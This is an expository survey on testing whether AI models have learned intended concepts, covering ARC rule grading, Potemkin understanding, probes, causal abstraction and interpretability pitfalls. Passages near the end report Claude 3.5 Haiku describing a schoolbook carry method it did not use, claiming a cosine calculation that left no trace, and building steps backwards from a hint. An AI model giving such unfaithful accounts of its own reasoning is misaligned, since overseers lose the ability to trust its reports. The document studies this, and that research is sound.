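| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5% | 1% | 19% |

With text input, most of o3's and Gemini's errors were correct grids reached through an unintended rule. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colours in order of their code numbers and take the second, which happened to be right. In another, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled its surrounding rectangle least densely. That rule works for the examples and all of the puzzle's test grids, so nobody could detect the error from a benchmark score.

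With images, the more common mismatch was a good rule paired with a wrong grid. The team found signs of misreading, such as the wrong grid size, in 49% of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. In many of these failures, therefore, the model had identified the concept but misread the image.

People gave unintended or wrong rules with their correct grids much less often than o3 did, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Leaving out the human rules that nobody could classify raises the human figure from about 7% to 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received digits. People given digits might also notice patterns in the numbers, but nobody has tested this.

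#### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model could produce a grid in one way and then make up a rule to go with it. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid the model had drawn, and more than 90% did for every model. The grids included wrong answers. A rule that matches a model's mistake is less likely to be a standard explanation added afterwards, so this is better evidence than agreement on right answers alone. It is not proof, because other rules would produce the same grid.

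When the team ran 48 test grids three times, a model's stated rule received the same grade all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation may come from the grading, because four people who independently graded 192 rules agreed only 85% of the time on average. Either way, one stated rule is weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle, although the overall percentages were stable.

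A stated rule can also suggest an experiment. Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours, for example by comparing their numerical values. If models rely on the digits in this way, replacing them with other symbols should lower the models' scores. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced 0 to 9 with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its score on ARC-AGI-1, as the original ARC is now known, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another.

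Rules about shapes and positions don't depend on which symbols are used, so this supports the idea that GPT-5.2 had come to rely on digits. But the model may also have tracked unfamiliar symbols less accurately, which would be a problem of performance. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the familiar symbols but breaks the accidental patterns.

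#### More test grids for each puzzle

Grading rules takes a lot of human work. Testing them on more grids takes less, and can also expose accidental rules. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and tested eight openly available language models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

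Flawed puzzles are not the main reason. The team reviewed every puzzle by hand, and in 69% of them every one of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. Slips at a constant rate don't explain the results either, because if Qwen3.5-27B had a 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It must have done very well on some puzzles and poorly on others, as we would expect if it had found the full rule for some and a partial substitute for the rest. Differences in how hard the grids are to write out could produce the same pattern.

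The team also trained a small network on these puzzles alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases when given three examples of each puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The second figure is higher than that of any of the large language models, though they had only three examples. For this network at least, the main obstacle was a shortage of data, and three examples were too few to keep it from learning substitutes.

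### Finding a concept from examples in the prompt

The examples in an ARC puzzle usually fit several rules, so a solver may have good reason to state an unintended one. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) removes this ambiguity. Each of its examples lists seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a label that depends on a hidden rule, such as "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low or medium". The model is told what form the rule takes, and the researchers checked that only one rule of that form fits the 100 or 200 examples in the prompt.

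One study tested Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral Small 24B, all released by early 2025. When asked only to label new cases, the models were right 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they stated a rule and then applied it, they were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In a comparison on the same cases, applying the stated rule reversed about a third or more of the labels the models had got right without it.

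The rules the models stated consistently included too many attributes. No model ever named exactly the right set, and on average they listed about seven, nearly all of the attributes. The models did much better when the researchers told them the correct rule, so their errors did not come only from trouble applying rules.

Their predictions must therefore have used information that their stated rules left out, so the stated rules were a poor guide to the predictions. This doesn't show that the models had the concept but couldn't express it, because a model can score 75% without learning the rule, just by associating high values of one attribute with "yes".

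Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state the rules. On new concepts, it stated a correct rule 96% of the time, up from 0% before training. But the accuracy of its predictions fell from 64% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they trained it on both tasks together, it reached 97% on rules and 98% on predictions, and did nearly as well on types of rule that were not in its training data.

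The model trained only to state rules could give the right rule for almost every set of examples, but it labeled new cases at random. Stating a rule and following it were separate skills in that model, so an observer couldn't judge its predictions from a correct statement. Training on both tasks makes both outputs correct, but doesn't show that either depends on the other. To test whether the predictions depend on the stated rule, an observer would have to change whatever inside the model produces that rule and see whether the predictions change with it.

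### Correct definitions and failed use

People often check each other's understanding by asking for a definition or a few examples. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) ask whether this works for models. According to the summary in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the paper concludes that success on a benchmark supports a claim about understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people do.

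A teacher can use a few sums to check whether a pupil knows how to carry, because a pupil who doesn't will go wrong on almost any sum that needs it. A few sums are enough because people get addition wrong in only a few ways, and the questions cover those ways. The same sums would not detect an adder that fails only when a number begins with a secret sequence of digits, but no pupil adds like that. Luo and colleagues state the general condition that the questions must separate the right behaviour from every wrong behaviour on a list, but nobody has a complete list for a model.

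Mancoridis and colleagues use "Potemkin understanding" to describe a model that only appears to understand a concept because it correctly answers questions that would be enough to show understanding in a person. They tested whether models that could define a concept could also recognise examples of it, produce new ones and edit faulty ones. The models often defined a concept correctly but failed to use it. For example, a model might explain that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, then complete the verse with a word that doesn't rhyme.

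The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, and this needs checking too. Many students can recite a definition but not apply it, so a definition alone is a weak test for people as well. Some of the tasks also add separate difficulties, such as rhyming, which may be harder for language models than for people because most models process text in chunks of several letters. A model's failure to apply a concept it can define is good evidence that an observer should not rely on definitions, but it does not show that the model lacks the concept.

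#### A related test on 2026 models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell applied the idea to 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and to five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. This is not an exact repeat of the earlier studies, because the puzzles differ and the models state their rules as programs instead of in words. For each puzzle, the model had to produce the usual output grid and also do five other things:

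- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five input-output pairs follow the rule;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- find an input that would lead to a given output.

The five extra tasks reveal differences between models that don't show up in the standard score. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88% of the puzzles in the usual way, but completed all five extra tasks for only 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly on the usual task but completed all five for 58%. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the usual task, at 63%, but completed all five for 39%, nearly twice as many as MiniMax M2.5, which had solved 73% in the usual way.

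Much of the drop comes from multiplying the pass rates of five tasks. A model that passed each of five independent tasks 87% of the time would pass all five only half the time. The models did 7 to 19 points better than the product of their five separate scores. This could be because all five tasks drew on the same grasp of the rule, or because some puzzles were harder than others.

Unreliable execution accounts for part of the rest. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks for 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but for only 146 in both. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely, repeating one task exposed failures nearly as often as giving it different tasks. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while one task given five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of making up a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

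Models sometimes wrote a correct program but gave a wrong response in another task. These cases show that a model can write a correct rule as a program and still contradict it, although it did each task in a separate conversation and did not have the program in front of it. The response agreed with the program in only 21.1% of these cases, but a low figure was to be expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong response.

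The researchers also made 50 new puzzles, because the models had probably seen the public ones in training. No model succeeded at all five tasks on more than 8% of the new puzzles. Two or three team members tried each new puzzle in the usual way, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it, but no group of people attempted the five tasks. The result therefore does not establish the central claim of the Potemkin argument, that people who can answer the usual question can also do the rest.

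The programs also show why the domain has to be clear. One puzzle has only three-by-three grids, in which the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. An earlier project had extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on extended versions like this one, only about 3% were correct. They do not treat this as a failure to find the rule, because nothing in the original examples suggests the wider version.

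### From orbits to forces

An observer who can retrain a model can also test its rule with an inductive bias probe, the method described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The observer takes a model that is good at one task, trains it briefly on a small amount of data from a related task, and looks at how it extends what it has just learned. So little data is compatible with many extensions, so the one the model produces reflects what it had learned before.

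Their best-known example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict a planet's next position accurately. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then trained the network to predict forces, and used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. The law was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the network had not been using a single law of force to predict the orbits.

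This is a stronger test than adding more orbits, because many rules that predict the same orbits imply different forces. But the failure does not show that the network had no general rule for orbits. Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force, and a network might predict positions in a similar way. Such a network could be right about every orbit without representing forces. Whether it is missing a concept depends on whether the target rule was "predict the planets" or "apply Newton's law".

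Brief retraining may also fail to bring out something the network has. The test is fair only if the original task contains the information that the new one needs. For example, the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but orbits reveal little about that mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. A fair test therefore has to supply the masses or measure only how the force changes with distance.

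### How to read the ARC-AGI scores

Scores on ARC-type puzzles have risen quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 25% of ConceptARC, while people solved 91%. By 2025, o3 scored slightly higher than people on the text version, although the human score in that comparison was 73% because it counted only first attempts. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the official tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98%.

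These scores make it implausible that the best models depend entirely on lucky guesses. They do not show how often the models find the intended rule, because the official test grades only the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five of the other tasks for 58% of the public puzzles, 40 points below its official score. The two results come from different puzzles and different settings for how long the model could reason, so the gap does not measure missing competence, but it does show how much a model's score depends on what the observer asks for.

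ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive ones whose rules the solver has to discover by acting. A model takes part through a harness, the software that passes it each new observation, manages the record of what has happened so far and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record.

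The 37-point gap comes from how the software around the model handles the record. The 62.7% therefore reflects a problem of performance rather than the limit of Astra's competence at discovering rules, as with the misread pictures. The 99.9% was measured with one particular harness, so Astra may score differently with other software. Neither evaluation checked the rules that Astra inferred, and the studies that graded stated rules used older models.

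## Looking for the concept inside the network

When a model's answers don't match its stated rule or its written steps, an observer can't tell from the outputs alone where the answers came from. An observer with access to the weights can look for the source in the network's internal activity. The simplest method checks whether the activity contains information about a concept. Stronger methods change the activity to see whether the network uses that information, or compare the network with a whole algorithm.

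### Training a probe

To train a probe, the observer runs the network on many inputs and records its activity at one point, usually the output of one layer, as a list of numbers. The observer labels each input with the property of interest, such as whether a sum involves a carry. The probe learns to predict the label from the numbers, and the observer tests it on inputs held out of training. A linear probe can only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add up the results. A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network, so it can find more complicated patterns.

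The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and turning over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its predictions were nearly always legal, although it was never shown a board. It could have made them by keeping track of the board or by relying on surface patterns in the lists. A non-linear probe could read the board from the model's activity with high accuracy, but linear probes did badly.

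The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe can read the board too. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, and no linear probe can compute it from the two separate facts. A probe may therefore fail because the observer chose the wrong labels for information that the network does have.

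A successful probe can also mislead, because it may do some of the computation itself. The position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any network activity that preserves the list. A linear probe reduces this risk, but a good score is still weak evidence of how the network arrived at the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer, which has little room to follow the game one move at a time.

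A probe may also find information that the network never uses. For example, an adder that stores the last digit of a number also stores whether the number is even, and a probe could detect this even though the adder doesn't need it. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence only about what a network encodes, not what it uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical review of methods for explaining networks, makes this distinction.

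### Changing the activity

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello result with a story. You are playing Othello when you hear someone or something outside calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. It seems clear that the caller is using the seeds to keep track of the game, but to be sure, you could move a seed and listen for whether the calls change.

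In the Othello experiments, the researchers intervened on the network directly. They gave it a list of moves, then altered its activity so that the probe read a different board, for example one with a disc turned over. They let the network finish its computation and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. The predictions changed to match the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that, once researchers knew about the linear encoding, a simple linear change to the activity was enough.

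This is much better evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the activity affects the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* concludes that the encoded board "causally determines the model's outputs". The original paper claims only that the encoded board can control the network's behaviour "in certain situations". The experiments support no more than that, because they covered a sample of games and positions, and the network might choose its moves differently in others.

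Interventions can also mislead. If a network has two routes to the same output, blocking one may change nothing because the other compensates. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the blocked route. An artificial change may also activate a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The output would then change as predicted, and the observer could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses that route.

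### Matching a network to an algorithm

An intervention on the board tests one part of an explanation, while causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm. Researchers change the algorithm's variables and the network's activity, then check whether the effects correspond.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One possible algorithm first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The observer thinks that a certain part of the network's activity stands for S, and tests this with an interchange intervention:

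1. Choose two inputs, a base such as 1, 2, 3 and a source such as 4, 5, 7.
2. Run the network on the source and record the part of its activity that is supposed to stand for S.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace that part with the recorded activity.
4. Work out what the algorithm would do. It takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so it outputs 12.
5. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

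The observer repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The test can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer to every ordinary sum. For example, another way to add the three numbers is to compute T = b + c first and then output a + T. If the copied activity represented T, the network would combine T = 12 from the source with a = 1 from the base and output 13. But the test examines only one part of the network, and a different part might pass the test for T.

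Scores normally come from a sample of pairs, so the limits of random testing apply here as well.

The observer also has to decide which part of a layer's activity stands for S, and uses an alignment map to specify it. The map converts the activity into a new list of numbers of the same length, in which certain entries stand for S. It has to be reversible so that the observer can convert the list back after the swap. In the simplest case the map changes nothing, and particular units stand for S. With a linear map, combinations of units can also stand for S.

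Researchers usually train the map with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose how many entries will stand for S, run many swaps, and adjust the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. They then measure accuracy on new pairs. Because they search for the most favourable map, a high score may partly result from the search itself.

### Several explanations for one network

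In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that passes such tests has only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with one that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. There are many ways to build exclusive-or from simpler logic. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" use different intermediate steps.

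They first searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms could be running. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

They then worked in the other direction and found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they listed every way to label its units with logic gates that was consistent with the units' activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such labelings, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

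Some of these explanations differ very little, since adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. But this doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both get a perfect score. (Researchers have also published rival accounts of networks that learned the operations of finite groups.)

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place for one algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to four gates.

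These are still toy networks, and an exhaustive search is impossible in a language model. The team also checked a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209, because any circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

### When every algorithm fits

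A more general problem comes from the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can go in a numbered list, as all finite texts can;
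- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

This is enough, roughly, because each input produces its own pattern of activity. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from that pattern, compute the value S would have, and write it into the entries that stand for S. After a swap, the map can convert the altered list back into a pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, because such a pattern always exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every output.

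Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. In one task, the network had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Copying this variable from a sentence with the other order should therefore make the network choose the other name.

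The experiments used four sizes of a language model called Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained networks of all four sizes, which had random weights and could not complete the sentences. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map gave near-perfect scores throughout training, including before the first step. A perfect score with such a map therefore doesn't show that the network can do the task, let alone how it does it.

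The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. In another experiment, the network had to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. For two of three algorithms, non-linear maps gave near-perfect scores in every layer. For the third, which begins by copying the first item, the score stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the trained map was too small.

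#### What a linear map assumes

The theorem doesn't apply if the observer can use only linear maps. Its proof needs a map that can handle each input separately, but a linear map applies the same matrix to all of them. For a layer of 16 units, the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used are essentially rotations, with only 120 adjustable numbers however many inputs there are. A rotation can isolate a variable that the network already encodes along certain directions, but it can't do much computing itself. The match can therefore fail, so a successful match is informative about the network.

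In the experiment with names, the scores of linear maps rose with the largest model's own ability, as we would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But the linear scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may have added something the model had not learned. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable but say they cannot justify this formally.

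The restriction also assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which it fails for some concepts. If a linear map finds no match, the network may lack the variable or may store it non-linearly. A more flexible map can find variables stored non-linearly, but it can also find a match when the network lacks the variable. In the task with two pairs, linear scores dropped sharply in the third layer while non-linear scores did not, and we can't tell from the scores alone which to believe. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

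Linear maps don't solve the problem of multiple explanations either. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of units, without any trained map, and still found several algorithms that fitted perfectly.

### False positives and misleading scores

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

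*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks and adds a small one of its own. The test ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of the language model BERT, which had random weights. Parts of the network's activity seemed to correlate with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Because the network was untrained, these results can't show that it had learned what a positive review is. The paper calls this an easy case, because correcting for the number of tests removes the effect. In harder cases, a trained network's result is well above chance but not much better than that of a network with random weights.

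The scores researchers use to judge whether a method has recovered the right concepts also have problems. Researchers usually build artificial data from known concepts, such as the position and colour of an object, and compare those concepts with the numbers in the network's activity. One common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each concept with the number that tracks it best and averages the correlations. The score is 1 if every concept correlates perfectly with its paired number.

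*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on artificial representations of known quality. A representation made of pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many numbers as there were samples. With so many numbers and so few samples, some will match a concept by chance. These conditions are common. A language model's activity may contain 4,096 numbers, and researchers may test it on only a few hundred examples.

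Strongly correlated concepts can also raise the score. A representation in which every number mixed several concepts scored up to 0.97. A representation that has lost nine of ten concepts can even get a perfect score, because only the remaining concept has a number to match. The score can also be too low. It was only about 0.85 when a network stored an angle as a sine and a cosine, because neither number tracks the angle perfectly, although together they determine it.

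Another score, which measures how well a linear probe predicts the concepts, stayed close to zero for noise. But it doesn't show whether the network stores each concept separately or mixes them together. Joshi and colleagues recommend always reporting the score for pure noise in the same setting.

### When concepts are provably recoverable

Some theorems guarantee that a learned representation contains the true concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives one based on comparing classes. Suppose pictures of sharks depend on the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles on "ocean" and "shell". The observer knows which pictures show which animal, but not what the concepts are or how they combine to produce a picture.

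Zheng and colleagues consider a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of pictures for each class and uses no more links between classes and concepts than there really are. They prove that the part of the model that represents what is unique to sharks does not depend on "ocean" or "shell". Comparing sharks with turtles doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a class that has only one of them could help. If the classes differ enough overall, the model recovers every concept that varies between classes.

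Even with the guarantee, the model may list the concepts in any order and measure each one on its own scale, so somebody still has to find out which entry stands for "shell". The exclusive-or network that swapped zeros and ones had the same ambiguity.

The theorem also assumes that each picture determines its concepts, and that the concepts vary independently within a class. These assumptions concern the world that produced the data, so an observer can't check them by examining the network. A finite number of pictures also can't show that the model reproduces the distributions exactly. The theorem applies to models that explicitly represent how concepts produce pictures. To apply it to an ordinary language model, an observer would first have to show that the model has this structure.

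### Which explanations to trust

A simple control for these false positives is to repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the untrained copies score as well as the trained network, the result is not evidence of what the network has learned. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues fail this test. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 copies can be enough. If the trained network were no different from them, its chance of having the highest of the 21 scores would be about 1 in 21, or just under 5%. But the control only rules out explanations that would fit any network of that design. It can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network but not the copies.

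A good explanation should also predict things it wasn't fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, interchange intervention accuracy was low. The map had learned facts about particular names instead of a general match between the network and the algorithm. On new sentences with familiar names, though, maps did well even for untrained networks, so held-out examples of the same kind are a weak check. An explanation would be more convincing if it correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen, such as which sums with long carries an addition network will get wrong.

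A third reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets us predict and control the network.

I think this is right for some purposes. If an observer wants to know whether a network is correct on its whole domain, and every explanation that passes the tests implies that it is, it doesn't matter which explanation is true. It does matter if the explanations imply different outputs on untested inputs, or if the claim is that the answers come from a particular concept, such as a carry, and only some of the explanations include that concept. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, finding the one algorithm that a network implements requires evidence that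 excludes the others.

An observer may also be able to compare two networks without choosing a description of either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) change parts of each network that don't contribute to its answers, to produce many variants that should work the same way as the original. They then check whether variants of one network resemble each other more closely than they resemble the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably use the same method.

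They tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks by hand to follow six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

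An observer could use this test to compare a trained network with one built to follow the target rule. But the test needs a reliable way to tell which parts of a network don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues show that many different circuits can appear to be the one that matters. The result is also only statistical evidence that the two networks are alike.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Studies of arithmetic in language models compare a model's account of its method with its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates Claude's activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they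 drew a graph of how the features influence each other and the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by changing the activity inside Claude itself.

For example, Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it first identified the state as Texas, then found its capital. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This swap is in effect an interchange intervention on the variable "state". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut that worked alongside the two steps, so the two steps were not the whole explanation.

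Anthropic's research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum, another determined its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. This can work because only one number in any run of ten ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum in the nineties, it must be 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. An observer who graded Claude's description would be right to mark it as a correct account of how to add, but wrong to conclude that Claude had used that method.

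The two accounts predict different errors. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 will answer 85. A model that combines an exact last digit with a poor estimate could answer either 85 or 105. An observer could therefore look for answers that are ten too high, which a forgotten carry can't explain.

Internal evidence sometimes supports a model's account of how it reached an answer, and sometimes doesn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it gave the cosine of a large number and claimed to have calculated it, they found no sign of a calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to it.

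Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their published successes show only a small fraction of what the model does. The two routes to 95 are therefore well supported as part of how the model computes this one sum, but there may be other parts.

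This method is right on every sum of two-digit numbers only if the last digit is always correct and the estimate always falls in the right range of ten. Tracing one sum can't show that either condition always holds. With numbers this small, it would be easier to check by asking Claude for all 8,100 sums.

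## Turning an explanation of the weights into a proof

Two teams studied the same kind of small neural network, which had learned to combine the members of a finite group, such as the whole numbers modulo 101. Both teams had evidence from the weights, but they reported different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that they check a series of yes-or-no facts about the answer.

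In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts by trying to turn each one into a proof. If we know how a network gets its answers, we should be able to prove that most of them are right without running it on every input. Such a proof, called a compact proof, certifies a minimum accuracy over the whole domain and is much shorter than a record of running the network on every input.

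### Groups and the networks that learn them

Addition modulo 101 shows what all groups have in common. One member (here 0) leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and bracketing a longer calculation differently doesn't change the result.

Permutations also form a group. A permutation rearranges objects in a fixed set of numbered places, and we combine two permutations by doing one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs for a network to combine. We write x ⋆ y for the result of doing y first, then x.

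The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer stores a number for every possible x and another for every possible y. The unit adds the two numbers for the current input and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result raises or lowers the score of each of the 120 possible answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

Chughtai and colleagues noticed that the numbers in each unit come from a representation, a way of writing permutations as matrices so that multiplying the matrices combines the permutations. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and compares the product with each candidate answer. Stander and colleagues noticed that each unit depends on a much simpler property, such as whether x ⋆ y moves the object in place 2 to place 5. If it does, the unit's two numbers cancel. Otherwise,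 the unit may become active and favour answers that don't make that move.

Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined, but neither account fully explained how the units work together. The matrix account didn't explain how a layer of ReLU units could multiply matrices. The other account was consistent with many choices of numbers, including some that would make the network give wrong answers.

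The structure they had missed is fairly simple for permutations of objects. After y, each object is in some halfway place. A candidate answer z also implies a halfway place for each object, which we can find by starting from where z puts the object and undoing x. The network in effect gives every place a number. For each object, if the implied place has a larger number than the actual one, the network lowers z's score by the difference.

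Take three objects, and let places 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3. The table shows what happens to the wrong candidate we would get by doing x first.

| Object's starting place | Actual place after y | Place the wrong answer implies | Difference in numbers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
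| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |

The wrong answer gets a total penalty of 3. The right answer implies the actual halfway places, so its penalty is zero. Every other answer gets a positive penalty, as long as no two places share a number. Both columns contain the same places in a different order, so the differences add up to zero. If any difference isn't zero, at least one must be positive. A network that followed this circuit exactly would therefore be right on every input.

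With five objects, the circuit needs 25 units, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place. The number of units needed also explains why networks in the 2023 study learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs 25 units and the rare kind needs 100.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

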